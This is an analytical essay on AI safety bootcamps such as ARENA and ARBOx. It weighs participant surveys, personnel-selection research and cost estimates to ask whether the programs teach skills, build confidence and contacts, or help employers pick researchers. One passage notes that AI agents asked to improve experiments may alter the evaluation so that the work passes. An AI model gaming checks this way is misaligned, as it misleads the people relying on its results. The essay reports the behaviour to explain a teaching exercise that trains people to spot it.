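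ARENA also asks participants an open question about the most valuable thing they gained. In run 8, 18 of 26 respondents mentioned machine learning skills and knowledge, well ahead of anything else. Only 11 of 26 did in run 6, fewer than mentioned personal connections or confidence, and 14 of 29 did in run 7. So even participants haven't consistently mentioned skills far more often than other benefits.

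Participants in ARBOx, the two-week version in Oxford, rated their agreement with statements about how the program might have helped them. James Lester, president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, reports average agreement of 9.15 out of 10 that it helped with "developing technical skills in ML for AI safety". He reports much lower agreement with the statements about signalling but doesn't give the figure. People who arrived with more safety research experience seemed to find the course at least as useful for their technical skills as those with less, but Lester doesn't put much weight on that pattern because the groups differed in too many other ways.

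The gap between the two ARBOx answers is less informative than it looks. Participants spent two weeks writing code and can remember learning how. On the last day, they can only guess whether an employer will later think better of them for attending, so a program could be a very valuable signal without its participants knowing it.

### How far to trust the ratings

The standard behind a self-rating can change during the course. Suppose a participant arrives thinking that interpretability is a small subject and gives themselves a 5. Five weeks later they know how much there is to it, realize that a 3 would have been fair, and give themselves a 6. They have improved by three points, but the survey records one. Some participants in run 6 said something like this had happened to them, and ARENA accepted that its figures might understate what they had learned.

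The error can also go the other way. In the next two runs, ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, partly out of concern about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about something to overrate themselves. In run 7, participants split about evenly between thinking they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it right. In run 8, most thought their first ratings had been about right, a sizable minority thought they had been too low, and only two people thought they had been too high. By their own account, the gains in run 8 are probably a little too large, though this check is also a self-rating.

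Run 7 participants initially rated themselves 6.1 on average for building a DQN agent. Run 8 participants rated themselves 3.3, although run 8 had more applicants per place and more people with doctoral training. ARENA took the high ratings in run 7 as a sign of an unusually strong group, but suggested that the ratings in run 8 were low because doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. That may well be true. But if modesty can explain much of a gap of nearly three points between two groups, participants becoming less modest could explain part of a gain of four or five points within one group.

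Confidence can also rise without skill. A participant may have passed every test with help from a partner who saw the answer first, a teaching assistant who pointed to the faulty line, and an occasional look at the solution. At the end, they sincerely believe they could write attention from scratch. A month later, with an empty file and no tests, they may find that they can't. ARENA's last survey comes on the final day, when the material is fresh and participants are about to leave their friends. Lester gives a similar warning about ARBOx's figures, and the Oxford organizers have started a six-month follow-up.

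The ratings also have no comparison group of people studying at home. Three people with places on run 6 deferred to run 7. Surveying such people twice while they wait would give a rough idea of how much they learn without the course, although three is far too few for a firm conclusion.

Graded work would be better evidence than ratings, and an earlier program, ML Safety Scholars, had plenty of it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran this online course for about ten weeks in the summer of 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students had to score about 70 percent on most assignments to pass, and that they mostly did well on a final exam in deep learning. This shows that many students knew the material at the end, but without an equivalent exam at the start, it doesn't show how much of it the course taught them.

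Using grades also caused problems. About 40 percent of the students didn't complete the course, so the good results describe only those who stayed. The organizers suspected 19 students of plagiarizing assignments, and struggling students did it more often. Students also had money at stake, since the program paid a $4,500 stipend. A bootcamp could avoid most of these problems by setting a short supervised task on the first day and a similar one on the last, with no effect on anyone's place or stipend. It could mark both tasks using the tests already in its notebooks.

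### Whether research needs this skill

Even a perfect test of the exercises would not show whether they make anyone better at research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that they help less than people assume. ARENA's exercises are small and come with a right answer and a ready-made test, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiment to run, set up the machines, and work out whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bug in the code. For example, participants mostly use the training settings they are given, so they get little practice in finding good settings or noticing when bad ones are the problem. The essay suggests replacing most of the exercises with short research projects.

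An ARENA graduate who had also completed MATS agreed in a comment on the essay. The graduate wrote that the drilling had done little to improve research and that the most valuable technical content would fit into about a week. They could name many excellent interpretability researchers who had never done such exercises. These researchers show that people can learn the work in other ways, though it may have taken them longer. The graduate also thought that most people in AI safety would be better off attending ARENA than not, mainly because of the people and the setting.

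James Hindmarch, who leads the ARENA program, replied that many programs already offer research projects and relatively few teach the groundwork. Hindmarch expected four weeks of projects to be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but doubted that enough of them would apply, because people generally struggle to learn it alone. TARA's figures support that doubt. TARA also points out that fellowships such as MATS expect applicants to have substantial practical experience, and a strong programmer from another field has to get that experience somewhere. The exercises can help such a programmer a lot, even if they teach none of the judgment that research requires. They help much less for the eight people in ARENA's eighth run who came from safety work or fellowships, if those people could already build and test a model.

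The case against the exercises is stronger now that AI can write most of the functions participants spend their days on. ARENA used to tell people to work without AI help, reasoning that writing out the matrix multiplications in attention gives a feel for how it works. McDougall now leans toward letting AI do more of the coding, so that people cover the material faster and write by hand only the exercises that seem worth it.

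Some of McDougall's newer exercises come closer to teaching research judgment. In one, learners get an experiment that tries and fails to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity, and they have to find out why it fails. McDougall included exercises like this because AI agents write decent first drafts of experiments but, when asked to improve them, may alter the evaluation so that the work passes. AI has made the ability to spot this more useful, and the ratings in ARENA's surveys barely measure it.

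## The case that participants mainly gain self-knowledge and contacts

A third view is that bootcamps mainly give participants a few weeks to find out whether they enjoy the work and can keep up, and to meet people in the field who can help them. On this view, the exercises are useful because they give a realistic taste of the job, and how much of the code participants remember matters less.

### How this differs from screening

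An employer who uses a bootcamp as a screen needs someone to watch the participants, compare them and report honestly. Participants testing their own fit don't need any of that, because they can tell whether they enjoy the work. An employer might never learn this, since job applicants have good reason to hide their doubts.

If participants mainly gain self-knowledge, a bootcamp can succeed even when someone goes back to web development. An employer would see a wasted place, but returning may be the best possible result for the participant if the decision is right. Safety organizations benefit too, since they avoid spending a senior researcher's time on someone who would soon have left.

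Contacts don't depend on grading either, and they can help an average participant as much as an outstanding one.

### AI Safety Camp

One observer has tried to quantify these benefits for AI Safety Camp, which is a part-time project program rather than a bootcamp. Teams spend about a hundred hours on a piece of safety work and present it at the end. One online edition ran for five months, so a hundred hours would come to about five a week. Participants had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years and had good technical skills but lacked research experience.

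For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher interviewed some participants and mentors, without saying how many. Before the interviews, the researcher attributed 35 percent of the camp's value to signalling, 25 percent to research output and 15 percent to learning. Afterwards, the researcher attributed 35 percent to testing fit, 30 percent to signalling, 15 percent to research output and the rest to other things.

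The interviewees had picked projects that excited them, but admitted that the camp was short and they hadn't been very ambitious. They often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which the author counted as a success. More often, people came to feel that the research was real and that they could contribute to it. Most mentors only gave occasional advice and proofread the final write-up, which may explain why learning about AI was no longer a large part of what participants gained.

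These percentages are one person's estimates, and a few memorable conversations could have shaped them. The camp's program coordinator replied that the estimates matched their own impressions of the first five camps, and a co-organizer of three camps later agreed with the description. Both know the program well, but they were also relying on impressions. The coordinator added that contacts had mattered a lot to some careers, but couldn't see how to give them a separate percentage because they overlap with signalling and testing fit.

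The camp does show that a program can offer these benefits without assessing anyone. Its organizers considered evaluating participants so that they could recommend some to senior researchers, but decided against it because they feared it would spoil the collaboration. One participant, a 61-year-old novelist, joined a team designing a role-playing game about alignment. An employer would have learned little from watching this, but the novelist came away with friends in the field, a clearer message for the public and a feeling of knowing much less about alignment than before.

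### Confidence and contacts at ARENA

The ARENA bootcamp asks participants at the start and end how confident they are, out of 10, that AI safety is the right field for them. At the end it also asks how valuable it was to be based in the shared London office. The table gives these ratings and the main gains participants named for five runs, beginning with the September and October 2024 run, which 33 people attended. The last three rows show how many people mentioned each gain.

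| | ARENA, run 4 | ARENA, run 5 | ARENA, run 6 | ARENA, run 7 | ARENA, run 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the field | 7.7 → 8.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 | 7.7 → 8.4 | 8.3 → 8.7 | 7.4 → 8.7 |
| Value of the office | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| People describing their main gain | no count | 23 | 26 | 29 | 26 |
| Contacts | most common | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Confidence to do technical work | third | 6 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
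| Skills and knowledge | no count | 13 | 11 | 14 | 18 |

Across runs 5 to 8, 56 of 104 people mentioned skills, 47 mentioned contacts and 36 mentioned confidence to take on technical work. Many mentioned more than one. People mentioned contacts almost as often as skills, so participants would probably miss the contacts badly if they studied the same material alone.

Confidence to do technical work could support either the teaching view or this one. Someone may feel ready to start a project because they learned to train a model, or because they saw other capable people get stuck on the same exercise and recover.

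In run 7, 26 of 29 participants rated the office 10 out of 10 and the other three rated it 9. Such high scores give little indication of what people valued there, since the office provided meals, desks and a reason to get up in the morning as well as contacts. The written comments are more specific. In run 8, participants repeatedly told ARENA that they had learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. One heard about opportunities they would otherwise have missed, and two were in hiring processes that had begun because they were there. Four participants found the office so crowded that they struggled to concentrate.

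The 2025 Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp offers a rough comparison. It taught ARENA's material to 12 people, who studied remotely for five weeks and then met for a week of projects. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, by the two organizers, reports that they encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but participants worked together only a few times. Participants lived in time zones from East Asia to the American West Coast and went through the material at different speeds. The organizers also thought they should have arranged regular social events from the start.

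AI Safety Camp's interviewees tended to think they would prefer working remotely to meeting in person, though they hadn't tried both. Their teams had a joint project, so they had to talk to each other. Bootcamp participants can do exercises alone, so a shared building is probably more important for them.

### Confidence after two weeks

If confidence and contacts are the main benefits, a short course might provide most of them. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* reports that at least four people went from ARBOx, the two-week course in Oxford, to selective research fellowships: two to LASR Labs, one to MATS and one to Anthropic's program. The essay adds that all four would probably have had a good chance without ARBOx.

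Surveys and private conversations suggest to Lester, who worked on admissions and evaluation for two ARBOx runs, that much of the course's value lies in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people would struggle to get by studying the material alone. Lester also thinks that each extra week probably adds less of these, which could explain why a two-week course has a strong placement record. For example, a participant may gain confidence in the first ten days by finding that they can read an interpretability paper and reproduce part of it. Three more weeks would teach them other methods but would probably add less to that confidence.

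This is plausible, but four people are too few to establish it, and careful admissions would explain their success equally well. ARENA's surveys don't help much because they measure confidence only at the beginning and end of the course. Asking the same question every Friday would show whether confidence levels off after two weeks. Of the 19 ARBOx participants who answered a survey after the second run, 14 were happy with the two-week length and five wanted a longer course.

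Some of the confidence may come before the course starts. The ARENA graduate who had also completed MATS listed the validation of being accepted among the most valuable things they got from ARENA, along with the relationships and the confidence to pursue research. Here the applicant was the one who used the result of the admission screening, and ARENA could have provided that validation without running the course.

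### Encouragement or sorting

ARENA takes the rise in participants' average confidence during run 8 as a sign that they can use the program to test their fit. This is weak evidence, because a real test should show some participants that they are a poor fit.

Suppose a rating of 7.7 means that someone sees a 77 percent chance that the field is right for them. Call this probability *p*, and call their estimate after the course *p*′. If they judged the evidence sensibly at the start, then

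E[*p*′] = *p*,

where E means the average over everything they might find out during the course. Anyone who could expect to become surer would already have reason to be surer now. Across a whole group, therefore, the rises and falls should roughly cancel out.

In run 4, participants' average confidence that the field suited them rose from 7.7 to 8.2, and only two of the 33 became less sure. A course that settled the question completely would have left about 25 of them certain that the field suited them and about eight certain that it didn't, with the average still at 7.7.

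No course settles the question completely, and a rating out of 10 isn't quite a probability. Participants' new confidence may also be justified, either because they were too modest at first or because their new skills make the field suit them better. But average confidence rose in all five runs, as it would if five weeks among enthusiastic people mainly encouraged them.

Very few participants seem to conclude that the work is not for them. The two in run 4 had become less sure, but they may not have left the field. At the end of runs 4 to 8, 136 of 143 participants had a safety job, were trying to get one or planned to apply, assuming that ARENA counted each person only once. This included everyone in runs 6 and 7. The one exception among the 26 who finished run 8 still planned to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. Another person left run 8 partway through, but ARENA doesn't give the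 reason.

Much of this is probably because ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to go into AI safety, which excludes many people who could learn most from testing their fit. By contrast, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* recommends the camp especially to people who are unsure of themselves.

ML Safety Scholars, a less selective online course for undergraduates, lost more people. Woodside reports that 12 of the 41 students who dropped out wanted to spend their time on other things, and eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than they had expected. The course also reduced some graduates' desire to do safety research. This looks more like sorting, although the students who left to do other things hadn't necessarily found that research didn't suit them.

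Some organizers want to encourage people to work on AI safety, so they see a participant who decides against the field as a loss. ML4Good runs short bootcamps in several countries, and its founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. ML4Good picks about 20 participants from 130 to 150 applicants, and its 15-minute interviews are mostly about motivation and plans.

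Encouragement does a lot of good if it persuades an able but hesitant person to apply for jobs, but it harms someone who spends a year sending out applications and would have been happier elsewhere. ARENA itself calls the job market in technical safety highly competitive, and the employers MATS interviewed had no shortage of promising newcomers.

Participants may reconsider which part of the field suits them more than whether the field suits them at all. In ARENA's run 8, 18 of 26 said that their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four of them called the change significant. Nine preferred the interpretability week, eight preferred reinforcement learning and only one chose evaluations. A participant who switched from seeking interpretability work to seeking reinforcement learning work would have learned something important about their fit, but ARENA's question about confidence in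 the whole field wouldn't capture that. ARENA doesn't say which goals changed, so it's hard to know how often participants made such switches.

### Whether five weeks is too long

After its fourth run, ARENA described its program as a "comparatively low-cost" way for people to test their fit for alignment engineering. A reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid didn't seem a particularly cheap way for someone to find out that AI safety doesn't suit them. A hackathon, where people try a small research project over a few days, would cost much less.

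ARENA replied that its costs per participant were fairly low because it paid no stipends. It also argued that even able people can find that this kind of engineering doesn't suit them, and that two in 33 was quite a low attrition rate. It said hackathons were useful for a first taste of the field, while ARENA offered four weeks of thorough training and a week-long project.

This is a reasonable defense of ARENA as a course, but it weakens the claim about testing fit, because a course that changes few minds keeps few people out of the wrong career. Suppose both participants who became less sure rightly gave up on AI safety and each avoided a year in the wrong job. That would save 104 weeks in total, but the 33 participants spent 157 weeks on the course, allowing for the eight who skipped the optional first week and leaving out staff time and the cost of housing. A two-day hackathon would take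 the same 33 people about 13 working weeks, so it would save more time than it took if it spared just one of them a year in the wrong job.

Two days may be too short to test fit, since almost anyone can enjoy a weekend project and a bad weekend may only mean a bad choice of project. The calculation also leaves out everyone who became surer and started a suitable career sooner, as well as the skills and contacts that all 33 gained. Those benefits, more than the chance to test fit, would have to justify the five weeks.

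## How well a few weeks of observation predict research performance

A bootcamp is a good way to select people only if watching them for a few weeks predicts their later work better than a cheaper test would. No published study appears to have compared people's performance in an alignment bootcamp with the research they did afterwards. Redwood was in the best position to try, but it reported hiring only three of its first MLAB participants, far too few to show a pattern. The nearest evidence comes from other occupations, where psychologists have compared the results of hiring methods with workers' later performance since the early 1900s.

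The result is a validity, the correlation between a selection score and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the score is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. At 0.33, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average will typically perform a third of a standard deviation above average. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

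It may be easier to think about two candidates picked at random. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the one with the higher score turns out to be the better worker with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where *r* is the validity. That is a coin toss when *r* is 0, and 61 percent when *r* is 0.33.

### What studies of other jobs found

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) pooled 85 years of this research on 19 methods. Work samples ranked first, just ahead of tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers. Psychologists relied on these figures for two decades. Then *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated them and lowered most of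 the leading estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) revised a few again. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the newest figure for each method.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Picks the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
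| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Ratings by co-workers | 0.49 | no estimate | 66% |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | no estimate | 65% |
| Reference check | 0.26 | no estimate | 58% |

Most of the estimates fell because of a problem called range restriction. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, their scores differ little, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Similarly, height matters a great deal for getting onto a professional basketball team but is a poor guide to who plays best on it.

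Researchers therefore scale the correlation up, but Sackett and colleagues showed that they had scaled it up too far. Researchers had based the size of the correction on studies in which employers used the test to hire, which narrows the range of scores a lot. But in about 80 percent of studies, researchers tested existing employees who had been hired in some other way, so the scores were probably spread almost as widely as those of applicants. In the older data on structured interviews, the raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings of job performance raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Leaving out the correction for range restriction and adding newer studies gives 0.42.

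The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues replaced very old data with a review of 54 studies, 53 of which had tested existing employees. Neither the old figure nor the new one was corrected for range restriction.

Some psychologists think these revisions went too far. Sackett and colleagues replied to one group of critics in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, saying that they favor a correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't record how the employees got their jobs. The dispute matters most for ability tests. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of these tests at 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones, so an average over all jobs may understate their validity for research jobs.

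### Watching people at work

The job tryout is the closest of these methods to a bootcamp or a work trial. A firm hires people after very little screening, watches them for typically six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short. In the 1998 figures, tryouts predicted later performance less well than a work sample that a candidate could finish in a day or less, despite the much longer observation.

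Schmidt and Hunter suggest one reason is that supervisors dislike dismissing people, so they gradually lower the standard until nearly everyone meets it. A bootcamp's staff don't have to dismiss anyone, but they may find it just as unpleasant to tell an employer that a likeable participant was below average. The tryout figure is old, and Sackett and colleagues left tryouts out of their list because they had too little data. The figure is still the only published one for something like several weeks of observation.

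How assessors observe candidates seems to matter more than how long they observe them. Structured and unstructured interviews both take about an hour, but structured interviews have roughly twice the validity because the interviewer asks everyone the same questions and scores each answer. A teaching assistant who moves between pairs, helps whoever is stuck and forms an impression of each person is more like an unstructured interviewer. Everyone in a bootcamp attempts the same exercises, so the assessment could be highly structured, but only if somebody records how each person did.

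An outside employer gets even less information. Recruiters who asked ARENA's organizers whether anyone had stood out were checking references, a method with a validity of only 0.26 in the 1998 list. ARENA's answer should be better than most references because its staff have seen about 30 people do the same work, while most referees have seen only one.

In Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, ratings by co-workers had a correlation of 0.49 with job performance. Employers can rarely use such ratings to hire outsiders, because applicants don't normally work together. Bootcamp participants do, and one who changes partners often might be able to compare ten people by the end. Averaging ten ratings of the same person removes most of the effect of any one rater's quirks. Schmidt and Hunter report that friendship doesn't seem to distort the ratings much, but participants competing for the same few jobs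 might be less fair to each other than the soldiers and insurance staff who supplied much of the evidence.

All these figures depend on how well the studies measured job performance, and most used supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues cite a finding that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. A safety researcher's job is complex, and it may take years to find out whether a piece of research was any good.

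### What the extra weeks add

Staff at a four-week bootcamp can watch someone for about 160 hours, or 80 times as long as a two-hour test. A longer test is more accurate because lucky and unlucky moments average out. If the extra hours measure the same abilities as the first two, the validity of a test *k* times as long is

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)),

where *r* is the validity of the short test and *c* is its reliability, the correlation between a person's scores on two versions of it.

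A two-hour work sample with a validity of 0.33 and an assumed reliability of 0.6 would have a validity of 0.39 if it were extended to a full day of the same kind of task, and 0.42 if it were extended to four weeks. The first six extra hours would produce about two thirds of the improvement, and the other 152 hours would produce the rest. So if a bootcamp is just a very long coding test, an employer could get most of its predictive value in a day.

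The later weeks are more valuable if they reveal something the first day doesn't. Psychologists call the improvement from adding a second measure its incremental validity. It depends on how well each measure predicts performance and on how far the two overlap. If their validities are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the correlation between them is *r*₁₂, the best combination of the two has a validity of

√[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)].

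Schmidt and Hunter combined a mental ability test, which has a validity of 0.51 for predicting job performance, with a job tryout, which has a validity of 0.44. They assumed a correlation of 0.38 between the two and got a combined validity of 0.58. Months of observation therefore added only 0.07 to the validity of an inexpensive test.

Observation looks more useful with the newer figure for work samples. Suppose a bootcamp's entry test has a validity of 0.33, observation is as good as a job tryout, and the two correlate at 0.5. Their combined validity is then 0.46, which is 0.13 more than the test alone. But if observation is no better than the test and the two correlate at 0.7, because both mostly measure how fast someone codes, their combined validity is only 0.36.

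A single test can't directly show how fast someone learns. Ability tests still provide some of this information, because they are good at predicting who will learn most in job training. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of that prediction at 0.56.

A bootcamp has a clearer advantage in assessing people from other fields. Work samples and job knowledge tests are only fair to candidates who already know the work. A physicist who has never trained a neural network would fail an interpretability task, however good they might become. After three weeks of the same lessons as everyone else, the physicist can attempt the task, and the result is some evidence of their potential.

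### What better hires are worth

Even an accurate method can cost more than it is worth. The standard formula for the gain from selecting people is

gain = *N* × *r* × *z* × *S* − *C*,

where *N* is the number of people hired, *r* is the validity, *z* is the average standardized score of those hired (how many standard deviations they scored above the average candidate), *S* is the yearly value of one standard deviation of performance and *C* is the cost of assessing everyone. The first part of the formula gives the gain for one year, so it needs multiplying by the number of years people stay.

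Schmidt and Hunter put *S* at a minimum of 40 percent of salary. Suppose an organization pays $150,000 and hires three of 30 candidates for three years each. Using the minimum, *S* is $60,000. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the value of *z*.

The cost estimates are rougher. Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £245,895 (about $318,000) in 2024. If that grant covered all of ARENA's fourth run and nothing else, it came to about $9,600 for each of the 33 participants. Open Philanthropy's later grant of about $1 million would come to $11,900 per participant if it covered three runs of 28 people. The comparison below uses $10,000 per participant, which excludes lost earnings. A three-month trial at full salary costs $37,500 per person, assuming the value of the candidate's work just offsets the cost of supervision. The two-hour test costs an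 assumed $200 per person for payment and grading.

The test is assigned the newer validity figure for work samples. The trial and the bootcamp are both assigned the older figure for job tryouts, although those tryouts usually lasted longer than the trial. This figure is generous for the bootcamp, because its exercises are less like the job than a trial is.

| | Two-hour test | Four-week bootcamp | Three-month trial |
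|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed validity | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Value of better hires over three years | $313,000 | $417,000 | $417,000 |
| Cost of assessing 30 people | $6,000 | $300,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Gain or loss | $307,000 | $117,000 | −$708,000 |

On these figures, the bootcamp is worth paying for compared with hiring at random, but the test is much better value. To match the test, observation at the bootcamp would need a validity of 0.64, higher than that of any single method in the 1998 list. Giving 30 people a trial would lose so much money that no employer would do it, and safety organizations save trials for a few finalists.

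This comparison counts the whole cost of the course as a cost of selection. If donors would pay for the course anyway because of what it teaches, using it to select people requires only the extra staff time to record observations. An employer that ran the course itself, as Redwood did, had to pay for both the course and the staff time, while one that recruits from ARENA pays for neither.

### After a hard entry test

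Bootcamps test applicants and then observe the ones they admit. Those participants are more alike than the applicants as a whole, so range restriction applies to them too.

ARENA's eighth run had 571 applicants for about 30 places. If the organizers had admitted the 30 highest scorers on one test, the standard deviation of scores among those admitted would have been 38 percent of that among all applicants, and the scores would have been nearly useless for telling the admitted applicants apart.

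Observation would suffer much less. Sackett and colleagues calculated that when a second measure correlates with the first at 0.5 or below, and the employer accepts more than a tenth of applicants, scores on the second keep at least 90 percent of their spread. ARENA is a little more selective, and they would keep 89 percent. Observation would still lose some of its validity, because the test has already selected for part of what staff would notice. Its validity among those admitted is

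(*r*ₒ − *r*ₜ*r*ₒₜ*D*) / √[(1 − *r*ₒₜ²*D*)(1 − *r*ₜ²*D*)],

where *r*ₒ and *r*ₜ are the validities of observation and the test among all applicants, *r*ₒₜ is the correlation between the two, and *D* is the share of the variance in test scores that admission removes, here 0.86. With validities of 0.44 and 0.33 and a correlation of 0.5, observation falls from 0.44 to 0.35. If it was only as good as the test to begin with, it falls from 0.33 to 0.22.

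ARENA also considers how likely applicants are to go into AI safety, so its participants probably differ in coding ability more than this example implies. The drop in validity would then be smaller.

These figures allow a fairer estimate of the value of observation. One employer hires the three highest scorers out of 571 applicants, and another admits the top 30 to a bootcamp and hires the three who do best there. Compared with an average applicant, each hire is worth about $57,000 more a year to the first employer and about $76,000 more to the second. Of the $76,000, $40,000 comes from the entry test and the rest from observation. Over three years, the second employer's three hires are together worth about $171,000 more than the first's, which is less than the $300,000 cost of the bootcamp.

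The bootcamp would pay for itself through selection alone if one standard deviation of performance were worth about 70 percent of salary, which could easily be true of researchers. Schmidt and Hunter call 40 percent of salary a lower bound and say the real figure is usually a good deal higher. If a few people produce most of the important results in AI safety, finding one of them could cover the cost of many bootcamps. But when performance is worth more, so is every other improvement in hiring, including a second, day-long work sample.

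### What staff see and what employers need

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that bootcamp observation predicts performance as well as a job tryout, in which people do the actual job. Bootcamp staff see people do exercises instead. They can tell who works quickly and who finds bugs by reasoning rather than by changing lines at random until the test passes. They also see who explains things well to a partner and who takes over the keyboard.

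The daily exercises show some things that matter for a research engineer. But because the notebook sets every step, they show little of the research taste and independence that the employers MATS interviewed were short of. When two people share a screen, it can also be hard to know who had an idea.

The capstone project is closer to research than the rest of the bootcamp, because participants have to find out for themselves whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. But most participants replicate a paper, so someone else has already decided that the question was worth asking. The project also lasts only a week, which is too short to show how a person responds when a project has gone badly for a month.

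Staff may still learn something indirectly, since a participant who keeps asking why a method works may go on to choose good research questions. Nobody has measured how strong that connection is, and a thoughtful participant could finish few exercises and look weak.

### How far researchers agree about good ideas

To assess research taste, staff would have to agree on what a good idea looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree on this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. Each group of four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

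Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. The preferences matched 53 percent of the time before the discussions, little better than chance, and 49 percent afterwards, so talking didn't help by itself. Agreement reached 68 percent only when a researcher was strongly confident in a preference after the discussion, as in 65 of the 353 comparisons. In the final test, which used 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, the estimated agreement was 77 percent.

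If scores follow a bell curve, 53 percent agreement means a correlation of only about 0.09 between two judges. Averaging several judges' scores is more reliable, but it would take about 22 judges to reach a reliability of 0.7. The sample was small, though, and if the true rate of agreement were 58 percent, seven judges would be enough. Few bootcamps could find even seven experienced researchers to read every capstone plan.

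The study probably makes people look worse at this than they are. The same model wrote all the proposals, and those in the basic comparison answered the same question, so they may have been close in quality. This is another case of range restriction, and proposals by 30 different participants would probably vary more. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to the paper's schedule and a commenter's estimate on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread the text.

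Even perfect agreement among the judges wouldn't show that they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful research. A mentor who works with someone for three months sees many of their decisions and how some of them turn out, which is much better evidence of research taste than one project plan.

Organizers can't yet leave the judging to AI. The best model in the original study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the final pairs, and no other model did detectably better than chance. Fable 5 matched them on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

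### When AI can do the exercises

AI is far better at the exercises, since each one comes with a test that a model can run until its code passes.

If participants may use AI, finishing an exercise reveals much less about them. In a hypothetical group, half the participants are strong and half are weak. Without AI, 90 percent of the strong participants and 30 percent of the weak ones finish the exercise, so someone who finishes has a 75 percent chance of being strong. With AI, 98 percent of the strong participants and 90 percent of the weak ones finish, and that chance falls to 52 percent. Failing would still suggest that a participant is weak, but only 6 percent of the group would fail.

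Harder tasks don't necessarily solve this. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten well-understood failures in AI models, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to attempt the same problems. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. A capstone project with a clear target and a score might therefore reveal little about the person who submits it.

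People still do messy work better than models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A bootcamp could learn more about participants from tasks like these, but someone would have to judge the results because messy work can rarely be tested automatically.

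The published validity figures all come from studies too old to show how well a coding test predicts performance when candidates can use AI coding tools. Take-home tests probably lose more predictive value than observation does, because staff in the same room can ask a participant why a line of code is there, or notice that they accepted a wrong answer without checking it.

AI help could change the earlier comparison between the two employers. Suppose it cuts the validity of the entry test from 0.33 to 0.10, and the test's correlation with observation from 0.5 to 0.2. If observation keeps its validity of 0.44, the advantage of hiring from the bootcamp rises from $171,000 to about $363,000, which is more than the course costs. If the validity of observation falls to 0.25 because staff mostly notice who has finished, the advantage is about $180,000, and screening alone no longer justifies the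 cost of the course. An employer could also have candidates take the two-hour test in a supervised room without AI, which would restore much of the test's old validity and cost far less than a bootcamp.

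## What would have happened without the bootcamp

A bootcamp could assess its participants perfectly and still not change who gets hired, if employers would have chosen the same people without it. ARENA's figures give some evidence on this. On the last day of each run, ARENA asks participants whether they have a full-time job in AI safety. For some runs, it also reports how many had the offer before they arrived and how many entered a hiring process because of the program.

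### Job offers at ARENA

The table covers the five runs from September 2024 to June 2026.

| | ARENA, run 4 | ARENA, run 5 | ARENA, run 6 | ARENA, run 7 | ARENA, run 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Confirmed full-time safety positions | 4 | 8 | 4 | none reported | 6 |
| Offers held before the run began | not stated | most of the 8 | not stated | – | all 6 |
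| People in a hiring process | not stated | not stated | at least 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Hiring processes credited to ARENA | not stated | not stated | at least 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People applying or planning to apply | 24 | 19 | 23 | 24 or 25 | 13 |

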